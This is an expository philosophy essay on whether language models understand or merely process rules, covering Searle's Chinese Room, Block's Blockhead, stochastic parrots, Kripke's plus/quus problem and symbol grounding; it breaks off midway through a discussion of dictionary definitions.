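# Whether learned systems understand or merely process rules

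## What it means to say that a system understands something

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote down. Most learned systems today are neural networks, and the most familiar are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can answer questions about strawberries, chess openings and grief, often well. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether it understands any of these things, even when they agree on what it can do.

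In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that a machine might imitate speech but could never give a fitting reply to whatever anyone said in its presence. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models appear to give such replies. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that the machine merely processes rules, without understanding what its words are about.

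People who try to settle whether a system understands something tend to use one of two criteria. On the embodied criterion, understanding requires perceiving, acting or feeling with a body, so a system that has only received text does not understand strawberries. On the internal criterion, understanding requires having the right representations and procedures inside the system, whatever body it has, if any.

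### How a language model learns

A neural network is a very large calculation carried out by layers of small units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the wanted output, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After millions or billions of these adjustments, the network does the task well.

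In a language model the task is to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (English words mostly come out whole. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a German title by Einstein whose 12 words make 27 tokens.) Each token becomes a list of numbers, an embedding, and the layers revise that list in the light of the surrounding tokens. At the end the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next:

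P(next token | all the tokens so far)

In an illustration from the same textbook, the network assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 as the next token after "So long and thanks for". To write, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The first and longest stage, pretraining, resembles a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon played with volunteers around 1950. They guessed a hidden passage letter by letter, and he corrected each wrong guess. A language model guesses token by token, and every correction changes its weights, the numbers that determine its guesses. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model's guesses improve with knowledge of the subject as well as spelling. Some arithmetic helps it continue "The square root of 4 is", and some botany helps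 it continue "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by".

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, people, or sometimes other models, choose the better of two answers, and training makes the chosen kind more likely. Finally, developers have the model work on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics, and reward correct answers.

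A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces while processing an input, are new for every input. Whatever the model picks up during a conversation exists only in the text of that conversation and in the activations, and it is gone when the conversation ends.

### Three things "processing rules" can mean

The charge that a machine merely processes rules runs together three different descriptions.

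Saying that a machine merely processes rules sometimes means that it executes rules a programmer wrote for the task. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, worked this way. It imitated a psychotherapist by using rules he had written to match patterns in what the user typed and substitute words, so a statement about the user's mother might come back as a question about her. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people became so involved with the program that some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed, which suggests that people readily see understanding in a machine.

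A system can also conform to a rule without containing it. A falling stone conforms to the law of free fall without consulting it. Language models mostly conform to the English rule of subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", they favour "are" over "is", although the nearest noun is singular. We can observe this in their output without knowing what internal process produces it.

Computing with learned weights is different again, as *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows. It is 200 lines of code that train and run a complete small language model. Trained on about 32,000 first names, the model learns to make up new ones that sound plausible. The code contains no rules about vowels or which letters tend to end a name. It specifies how to multiply, add and adjust numbers, and whatever the model has picked up about names is stored in about 4,000 weights set by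 training, not by a programmer.

A language model executes rules that a programmer wrote, but those are rules of arithmetic, and the same ones would serve for names, chess or case law, so they don't show whether the system understands any of the three. Its output also follows regularities, as does the speech of anyone who talks grammatically. The interesting claim is about the learned weights. Saying that they "merely" process rules requires an argument, because researchers have to find out what the weights compute.

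Millière and Buckner call one way of skipping that work the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, it does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. But later stages of training reward other things, and the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe the system. Natural selection shaped animals to leave offspring, for example, but that isn't all they do. Rejecting the inference removes one quick argument that language models don't understand anything, but it doesn't show that they do.

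### Understanding as grasping connections

Philosophers who write about understanding usually start by contrasting it with knowing facts. A student can memorise many facts from a textbook without grasping how they fit together, and so understand very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* observes that it is much harder to imagine someone who understands a great deal but knows hardly anything. Jonathan Kvanvig, whose 2003 book did much to revive the subject, defined understanding as a body of information together with "the grasping of explanatory connections" within it (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*).

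"Grasping" is a metaphor that the literature often leaves unexplained. The most useful attempt to explain it in literal terms comes from work on scientific explanation. Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have changed under different conditions, as well as why it was to be expected, and so lets us answer "what if things had been different" questions.

Stephen Grimm's *Understanding* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) applies this idea to the mind that understands. It describes a mental map of what depends on what, and calls the map "mobile" because changing the value at one point shifts the values elsewhere. A mechanic who understands engines has something like this map. She can make sense of an engine she has never seen, and can say which changes in one part will affect another part and which won't.

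Alison Hills breaks down the grasp involved in understanding why something happened into six abilities. If a house burned down because of faulty wiring, someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation of the fire and explain it in her own words. She can conclude from the state of the wiring that a fire was likely, and draw the matching conclusion from a different fault in another house. She can also reason back from the fire to the wiring, and do the same for the other house. A neighbour who knows the cause only because the fire brigade told him may be unable to do any of this.

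Some philosophers dispute that understanding takes special abilities. Kareem Khalifa replies that the abilities in question are ordinary ones that scientists use whenever they test an explanation. Christoph Kelp imagines an omniscient being that knows every truth, including which truths follow from which, but never infers anything. He thinks this being would understand everything, so understanding cannot require manipulating ideas. Defenders of the ability view can reject the example, since they never agreed that knowing every proposition amounts to understanding. Kelp's case still raises the question of whether understanding depends on what a mind contains or on what it does. That question becomes practical with machines, because researchers can inspect their contents and test their behaviour separately.

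### "S understands T"

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm (the same philosopher) and colleagues, two cognitive scientists and a computer scientist among them, apply these ideas to AI. They propose to treat every claim about understanding as having the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target, the thing S is supposed to understand.

Much of the disagreement over whether a system S understands T disappears once S and T are specified. The question "Do language models understand language?" specifies neither. S might be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model and the person prompting it taken as a unit. T might be English syntax or the meanings of words. One can consistently answer yes for syntax and no for word meanings.

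It is important to distinguish what constitutes understanding from what is evidence for it. A high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but the fever itself is a raised body temperature, which the patient has whether or not the thermometer works. A test score can be treated as either evidence of understanding or part of what understanding is. When law graduates pass the bar exam, most people take the score as evidence that they know the law, have some experience, and can handle cases that were not on the exam. The same score may be weaker evidence for a language model, which may lack the things that usually accompany the score in people. But anyone who thinks legal understanding simply is the ability to answer such questions has no reason to rate the model below a graduate with the same score.

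### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with two imaginary systems. Both take a number of seconds and return the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes

d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. On the same test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%.

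LOOK-UP can sometimes give the right answer when EQUATION doesn't. For t = 3 seconds, EQUATION returns ½ × 9.8 × 3² = 4.9 × 9, or about 44 metres, which would be right in a vacuum. But if a real ball, slowed by air resistance, fell only 42 metres in that time, and the table records that measurement, then LOOK-UP will be right and EQUATION wrong on a test that also uses real falls. For 3.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 60 metres, which is close, while LOOK-UP returns nothing if its table lists only whole seconds.

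Two imaginary scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, interpret the scores differently. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is all or part of understanding, so he concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats the scores as indirect evidence at best. She thinks EQUATION understands better because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP's table lists only some of that relation's consequences. Rerunning the test would not settle their disagreement, because they accept the same scores and differ over how scores relate to understanding. If they had seen only the scores and then learned how the two systems work, Dr Decode would have reason to change her mind about which one understands, but Dr Benchmark would not if he thinks performance is all there is to understanding.

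Dr Decode can find support in an older discussion of the same law. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, asked what makes one explanation deeper than another, and one of their examples is Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², with h for the height of the drop. They set beside it a doctored version:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = 4.9t²

When h is one of the listed heights h₀, h₁ and so on, one of the brackets is zero, so the long product is zero and the doctored law agrees with Galileo's. Between the listed heights, it gives wrong answers. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that it explains nothing, and compare it to a broken watch that is exactly right twice a day. An explanatory relation must hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual case, so that it still gives a true answer if the height changes a little. LOOK-UP has much the same defect. It can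 answer a few what-if questions (what if the ball had fallen for two seconds?), but only by jumping between stored points.

EQUATION is not especially deep either, because its figure of 9.8 is the value of g on Earth. On Mars, where g is about 3.7, an object falls roughly 17 metres in three seconds, but EQUATION would still return 44. Newton's theory is deeper because it calculates g for each planet, using g = GM/R², where M is the planet's mass, R its radius and G a constant of nature. Depth is therefore a matter of degree. Hitchcock and Woodward add that it can compete with accuracy, since a shallow generalisation fitted to local data may beat a deeper theory on that kind of data, as with the 83% and the 76%.

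This is not quite enough to show that Dr Decode is right, because Hitchcock and Woodward wrote about explanations, and an explanation is not yet a thing that understands. A physics textbook also contains the formula, but nobody thinks the textbook understands gravity. The system must at least use the formula, and use it where it applies. A physicist knows that ½gt² ignores the air and would not trust it for a feather, whereas EQUATION applies it to feathers and cannonballs alike. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that a scientist who took the ideal gas law as plain fact, rather than as an idealisation, would have a defective understanding of gases.

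Dr Benchmark could also give a better reply by keeping his view that understanding consists in performance and asking for a wider test. If the test includes times missing from the table, EQUATION succeeds where LOOK-UP fails. Both scientists then prefer EQUATION, Dr Benchmark for what it can do and the other for what it contains. They would disagree again over a system that contained the right formula but kept misapplying it, or over a table so large that no test could find a gap in it. The philosopher Ned Block's well-known thought experiment, Blockhead, uses a table of that kind for conversation.

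### Four kinds of account

The two doctors represent two of the four kinds of account that Chen and colleagues distinguish. On an internal-model account, whether a system understands something depends on its representations, algorithms or other internal properties. On an ability account, it depends on what the system can do, including with new cases.

The remaining two add a condition to one of these. A causal-history requirement is that the model or ability must have come about through the right connection with the target. An image classifier may sort certain pictures into "class 949", and that class is tied to strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. A felt-experience requirement is that the system must have had certain experiences. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is"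 means that the girl hasn't felt love, even if she can use the word correctly.

The internal criterion is another name for an internal-model account. Its more careful versions borrow from the ability accounts by requiring that the internal model affect behaviour, since a model that didn't would be an odd thing to call understanding. The criterion also avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs. Philosophers usually analyse knowledge as a kind of belief, but one can look for a representation of how distance depends on time without first deciding whether the system believes anything.

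The embodied criterion is mostly a causal-history requirement, under which a system must use its own body to make contact with what it understands. Some defenders also require feeling, which makes it a felt-experience requirement as well. Causal contact without a body does not satisfy the criterion. The image classifier is causally connected to strawberries through cameras and human labellers, but it has no body. A language model has a longer causal connection, through the people who wrote its training text. Anyone who holds the embodied criterion must explain why connections through other people's bodies are not enough.

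Some philosophers doubt that understanding depends so much on how it was acquired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Kvanvig, in which a reader's dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth. Kvanvig holds that the reader could still come to understand the period. Duncan Pritchard objects that understanding has to be acquired in the right way, and that a fluke like this doesn't qualify.

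Experience might also matter without being part of understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that living through love could be the only way to build an internal model of love, while the understanding would consist in the model and not in the experience. If that is right, the two criteria do not necessarily conflict. Bodily experience would be a way to reach the internal state, and experiments could test whether a system can reach the same state in another way, such as by reading a great deal.

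## Arguments that following rules is not understanding

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give similar answers because it contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

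Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program could understand a story merely by running. His argument, the Chinese Room, became the most famous case against machine understanding. It challenges the internal criterion in particular, because it is meant to apply to any program, regardless of the procedures it contains.

### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third batch, with more rules for which symbols to hand back. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (Schank's term for background knowledge about restaurants), the second a story and the third questions. To them, the rules are the program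 and the symbols he hands back are answers to the questions.

In time, the man's Chinese answers look just like a native speaker's, and from outside they are as good as his answers to questions in English. But he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument in three premises:

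1. Programs are formal. They manipulate symbols by shape, without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about the last election is about that election.
3. Form does not suffice for content. Nobody can get from the shapes of symbols, and rules for shuffling them, to what they mean.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The Chinese room is meant to support the claim that form is not enough for content, since the man has all the rules he needs for manipulating the symbols but does not understand what they mean.

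Searle concluded only that nothing understands solely because it runs the right program. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he left open whether something made of silicon could think. In his view, brains produce understanding through their biochemistry, much as mammary glands produce milk, and anything else that understood would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

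Critics have questioned how much follows from calling programs formal. A program that isn't running can't add, but a running computer is a physical process in which one voltage causes another, and the program determines how those causes are organised. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers that makes this point: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

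Searle would reply that the same program can run on water pipes or beer cans, so the program can't be the source of any special powers a particular machine has. But his premises alone don't settle whether the causal organisation that all these machines share is enough for understanding, so his argument depends heavily on the Chinese room thought experiment.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to focus on whether the man understands Chinese, because the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer. On this view, the whole system, including the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, understands Chinese.

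Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the Chinese symbols. He does the calculations in his head and can even work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, but he still doesn't know which squiggle means "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

That last step is doubtful, because something inside a person can do what the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, which depends on parts of the brain solving equations that the fielder may be unable to solve.

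David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, imagines the people outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, with memories and opinions that come from the program. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about whether this other mind understands it. Philosophers call this version the virtual mind reply.

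Searle reasonably objects that the only reason to suppose there is a second understander is that the right answers come out, and he disputes that right answers are enough to show understanding. He adds that we can also describe his stomach as processing information, but nobody wants to say that it understands anything.

The dispute is over whether a system can understand something that the person running it does not. I think the critics have the better argument here, because the man's ignorance doesn't show that nothing in the room understands. But they haven't shown that anything in the room does understand, and to do so they need to identify something about the program besides its answers, as the internal criterion requires.

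### The robot and brain-simulator replies

Other critics concede that the program in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and propose giving it a body. In this proposal, known as the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, which can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Its symbols would then be connected to real objects such as hamburgers.

Searle replies that anyone who makes this argument has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He also thinks the addition doesn't help. If the man were inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he received could come from the camera and some of those he handed out could move the legs, but he wouldn't know it. He would have more symbols to shuffle, and they would mean no more to him than before.

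The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a little man in the head is the wrong causal link between symbols and the world, not that every link would be wrong. His objection reflects a disagreement about meaning. Many philosophers of the period had come to hold that what a word refers to depends on causes outside the speaker's head, whereas Searle continued to think of meaning as subjective. If causes outside the head can fix meaning, it doesn't matter that the man can't tell which symbols came from the camera.

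Searle agrees with defenders of the embodied criterion that a program fed only with text doesn't understand, but he thinks that adding cameras and limbs would make no difference. Stevan Harnad defended the Chinese room argument against the systems reply, but he concluded from it that symbols need grounding in the senses.

The brain-simulator reply uses a different program, one that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the stories and answering questions about them. According to this reply, denying that the computer understands the stories would mean denying that the speaker does too.

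Searle then imagines the man operating a system of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in the brain, by following instructions about which valves to turn. Chinese goes in and Chinese comes out, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand it, because the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings without the brain's power to produce understanding. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make them wet, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

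The comparison with rain is less decisive than it looks, because although a simulated storm is not wet, a simulated game of chess is a real game that someone can lose. Searle thinks understanding is like rain because it depends on what a system is made of, while his opponents think it is like chess because it depends on how the system is organised.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals just as the cells did. She goes on speaking exactly as before. If Searle is right, she may at some point stop meaning anything by what she says, and neither she nor her friends will be able to report the change. His position is consistent, but it has the odd implication that losing understanding would make no difference to anything she did.

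Over the years Searle came to describe the argument in terms of consciousness. That version is easier to defend in one respect, because the man in the room would presumably notice if he had the experience of understanding Chinese. But the argument then supports the claim that understanding requires felt experience, and someone who thinks understanding is possible without consciousness has no reason to accept that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that awareness of meaning can't.

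### A rule book that nobody wrote

Schank's group built its program by hand, while a language model's weights come from training, but Searle thought his argument applied to neural networks too. His 1990 article replaces the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit in the network. Nobody in the gym knows any Chinese, and Searle sees no way for the gym as a whole to learn any. He adds that one machine working step by step can do any computation that many machines can do in parallel, so a single man could run the network alone.

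Searle is right that a single man could run a neural network by hand. Running a trained network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. At one operation a second, he could run Karpathy's name generator, which has about 4,000 weights, in a little over two hours per letter, without finding out that the letters made names. Llama 3.1 405B would take him about 26,000 years per token, but he would still be doing arithmetic and would still not learn Chinese. If Searle's argument is sound, it covers language models, because it makes no difference to the man whether a programmer or a training run produced the numbers.

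Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that the gym version of the Chinese room argument is fallacious because it infers that the whole gym doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that no person in it does. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either, but the speaker does.

Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in the same issue of Scientific American (1990) as Searle's article. In their example, someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. He is wrong, because a hand can't wave a magnet nearly fast enough to produce visible light. Searle answers that electromagnetic waves have physical powers that formal symbols lack, which brings back the dispute about whether a running program is only symbols. But the example does show that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about a process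 that has been slowed down enormously, as it is when a man needs 26,000 years to produce one token.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* builds its case on the suspicion that the Chinese room convinces people because they picture the wrong kind of rule book, one with entries such as "if you see squiggle, write squoggle". The essay says that the manuals in the room contain rules for turning one meaningless string into another, and nothing that connects the strings with meanings. A language model, by contrast, builds a map during training that uses thousands of numbers to give each word a position. "Shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree". On a simplified map with one axis for deadliness and another for speed, the tiger and the rattlesnake would both be far along the first, but the tiger would be much further along the second.

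This doesn't refute Searle as easily as Nonzero suggests. The room always contained something like a map, since the first batch of symbols was Schank's representation of what goes on in restaurants. And a man who multiplies two lists of numbers needn't know that one of them stands for a tiger, though his ignorance, as before, doesn't settle what the whole system understands. Defenders who relied on the systems reply could point only to right answers, and the map gives them something else to point to. They still have to show that a word's position relative to other words can be *about* tigers. The essay's answer relies partly on models that also take images, so it is close to the robot reply.

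### A table of every conversation

Searle dismissed the common objection that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should also credit a computer that behaves just as well. He replied that the problem is what he is attributing to other people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do. This reply works only against someone who already accepts that understanding is more than behaviour, which Dr Benchmark, for one, need not accept.

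A year after the Chinese Room, Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* offered a separate argument against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He first made the behavioural view as strong as he could, defining an intelligent system as one with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because this definition requires only the capacity, people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent. A system also can't qualify just because it happened to be asked questions it could answer.

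Block then described a machine that would pass the test. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is huge but finite. Suppose that a large team lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types another sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine only searches the list, and Block thinks that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers now call it Blockhead.

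If the machine makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black on one board and white on the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so his play seems brilliant to anyone who doesn't know how he does it.

Block argues that if a machine has general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own even if people built it, just as a child's intelligence is her own whatever her parents did. His case against the table therefore doesn't automatically apply to learned systems. He also denies that a system must work as people do to be intelligent, since intelligent Martians might process information very differently. He claims only that at least one way of producing the replies, looking them all up, doesn't count as intelligence.

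Block and Searle therefore disagree on an important point, although people often cite them together. Block thinks that the kind of processing matters and that some other program might be intelligent, whereas Searle thinks no program is enough. Someone can accept everything Block says and still hold the internal criterion, and his argument is one of the better reasons for holding it.

A behaviourist's best objection is probably to the time limit, since a Blockhead built for an hour-long test has no responses stored for anything after that. Block replies that one could make a table for a test of any chosen length. This is enough for a point of principle, but it falls well short of showing that any actual machine might be a Blockhead, which depends partly on the size of the table.

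### How large the table would be

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 20 tokens, about one longish sentence. Each position can hold any of the 50,000, so the number of possible texts is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹³·⁹⁸ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would be short by a factor of about 10¹⁴.

Most of those texts are gibberish, and Block's team would leave them out, but the table would still grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, the table would need 10²⁰ entries for 20 positions and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100, and an hour's conversation runs to thousands of tokens.

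A language model is tiny by comparison. Each weight of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 16 bits to store, roughly as much as one token. If the weights stored only verbatim text, they would hold about 405 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 15 trillion or more in the training data. Compression would let them hold more, but compressing text well requires exploiting its regularities, and a system that does this is doing more than looking things up.

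Blockhead is wrong as a description of a whole language model, and measurements also support this conclusion. Millière and Buckner cite 2025 work by Morris and colleagues, who found that language models have a bounded capacity for memorisation, and by Padmakumar and colleagues, who found that models produce text absent from their training data. They also note that models memorise some passages verbatim. A model may therefore be reciting in a particular case, and anyone crediting it with understanding a particular T has to rule that out.

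### Parrots

A subtler charge, from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is that language models are "stochastic parrots". They described a language model as stitching together bits of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. Such a model can produce new sentences without a table of conversations.

For this reason, a model's ability to produce new sentences is not a good answer to the charge. Karpathy's model makes up names that nobody has ever had, yet it would be odd to say it understands names. A better answer is based on what the model does with the material. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them. Joining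 familiar sequences wouldn't produce this so easily, since the training text contained no sequences of that kind. The models seem to have learned something about subjects, not merely about neighbouring words.

A network trained to predict the next token could reduce its errors by storing phrases, tracking grammar or keeping track of what the text describes, and the loss would be the same if these methods led to equally good guesses. People who call models parrots often cite this training, but concluding from it that models do nothing more than predict tokens is the redescription fallacy again.

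These results don't address the other half of the charge, that models work without reference to meaning. Grammatical agreement is a matter of form, so a defender of Searle could accept them all. If "parrot" means a system that only recombines what it has seen, experiments can provide evidence that a model isn't one, and some do. If it means a system whose words aren't about anything, we need an account of what makes words about something, and the training objective doesn't supply one.

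### Plus and quus

A system that handles new cases seems to have learned a rule, but it can be unclear which one. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues it correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he insists that he went on in the same way. His answers do fit a rule: add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on. His answers up to 1,000 fit this rule and the teacher's equally well.

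Saul Kripke developed this into a general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because what you always meant by "plus" was a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

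Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, much as the doctored law of free fall agreed with Galileo's at the listed heights but not at any others that mattered. Kripke's sceptic lets other people know everything about your past behaviour and everything that went through your mind. He asks which of these facts made it the case that you meant plus, not how other people could find out what you meant.

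Stating the rule for addition doesn't answer the sceptic. You might say that to add is to count out one heap, count out another and then count them together. The sceptic will ask why "count" didn't mean something that differs from ordinary counting when a heap has 57 things in it. Any rule you give consists of more signs, which also need interpreting. The man in Searle's Chinese room has the same problem with his rule book. Searle assumes that the man understands the English instructions, but the sceptic would ask what that understanding consists in.

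Searle himself made a similar argument against computers. In the Chinese room, he could decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading better than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics have replied that a real computer runs a certain program only if it *would* also have gone through the right steps on other inputs. This requirement rules out many fanciful claims about which program a thing is running, though it does less to settle what the symbols stand for.

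The same idea gives the most obvious answer to Kripke, known as the dispositional answer. You meant plus because you were disposed to say 125, even before anyone asked. Kripke raised several difficulties for this answer. Your dispositions are finite, and some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you are not disposed to give any answer. You are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, the dispositional answer seems to imply that she is correctly computing some function other than addition, whereas we want to say that she is adding badly. Kripke's more general objection is that meaning plus is supposed to settle what you *ought* to say, while a disposition concerns only what you will say.

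Defenders can appeal to what you would say if you had unlimited time and memory and made no slips. But it's hard to know what a person with unlimited memory would say about anything. And if "made no slips" means "gave the sums that addition requires", the explanation is circular.

Kripke found a different answer in Wittgenstein. No fact about a person taken alone makes it true that she means plus. We say that she does when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. This explains how mistakes are possible. However, a community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask what makes the community add rather than quadd. The answer also makes it difficult to say that everybody has made the same mistake, which surely happens.

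These answers lead to different conclusions about a learned system. Suppose a network adds ten-digit numbers correctly but makes mistakes with forty-digit numbers. It could be adding imperfectly or computing some other function perfectly. We can call a pocket calculator's wrong sum a fault because its engineers meant it to add, but nobody wrote the network's procedure. Its developers may have wanted addition, but the loss compared its answers with the correct ones on only finitely many examples, and infinitely many other functions also fit those examples.

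A language model might do rather well under the communal answer, since its responses mostly agree with ours and people have corrected it at length. But a calculator's outputs agree with ours too, so someone who takes this view has to explain what makes something a member of the community rather than one of its tools.

Researchers can also examine the network's internal workings, as they have done with a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. If they found a procedure that carries digits and doesn't treat numbers above 57 differently, they would have good reason to say that the network adds and sometimes makes errors, and better evidence for it than the answers alone. A sceptic may reply that "carries digits" is again our description of finitely many physical events, which we prefer because it's simpler. That is true, but it is true of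 every description of a mechanism, including "the heart pumps blood".

The problem applies equally to people. Kripke posed it about human speakers, whose brains are finite and who also forget to carry. Appealing to people's inner experience of meaning "plus" doesn't help, because no feeling contains the answer to 68 + 57, let alone to every other sum. So anyone who says that a network merely conforms to the rules of arithmetic while a child really follows them needs to say what the child has that the network lacks. The difference can't simply be a longer record of right answers, because the network's record may well be longer.

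## What bodily experience is supposed to add

A child usually learns to add with things she can handle. She pushes three apples towards two others, counts the lot, and may mind very much if her brother ends up with more. On the embodied criterion, this is what the child has and the network lacks: she has a body, and her arithmetic started there. But a body brings several things at once, and defenders of the criterion don't all have the same one in mind. At least four conditions run together in it. Each is meant to be necessary for a system S to understand a target T:

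- Contact: S has sensed T, or has sensed the things from which it forms its idea of T.
- Action: S can act on T, or on things like it, and adjusts to what happens next.
- Needs: things can go well or badly for S itself, and T makes a difference to how they go.
- Feeling: S has conscious experience, either of T or of grasping T.

Someone who says that machines need bodies in order to understand could mean that they need contact with the world, the ability to act in it, needs of their own, or feelings. A system can have some of these without the others. A security camera has contact with a car park but can do nothing in it. A factory arm that tightens its grip when a part slips is acting and adjusting, yet nothing is good or bad for the arm. A bacterium needs sugar and swims towards it, but few people suppose that it feels anything. Evidence for one of the four claims therefore may not support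 the others.

### A dictionary in a language nobody taught you

The argument that symbols need contact with the world to have meaning comes mainly from Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He took the Chinese room to show that a computer's symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning only for the people who read them. He then imagined having to learn Chinese with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads to more strings and never to anything you understand. This would be very hard but perhaps possible if you already knew another language, since codebreakers have read dead languages by relying on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible if Chinese were your first language, and a program that has only symbols is in that position.

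Even if some words must be learned through bodily experience, others can be learned from definitions. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2008) asked how many words a reader must already know before a dictionary can supply the rest. A tiny dictionary might define "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big" and "huge" as "very big". A reader who knows only "not" and "very" can't work out any of the three, because "big" and "small" are defined by each other and "huge" depends on "big". If someone shows her what "big" means, she can work out the other two. In general, she needs to know at least one word from every such circle of definitions.

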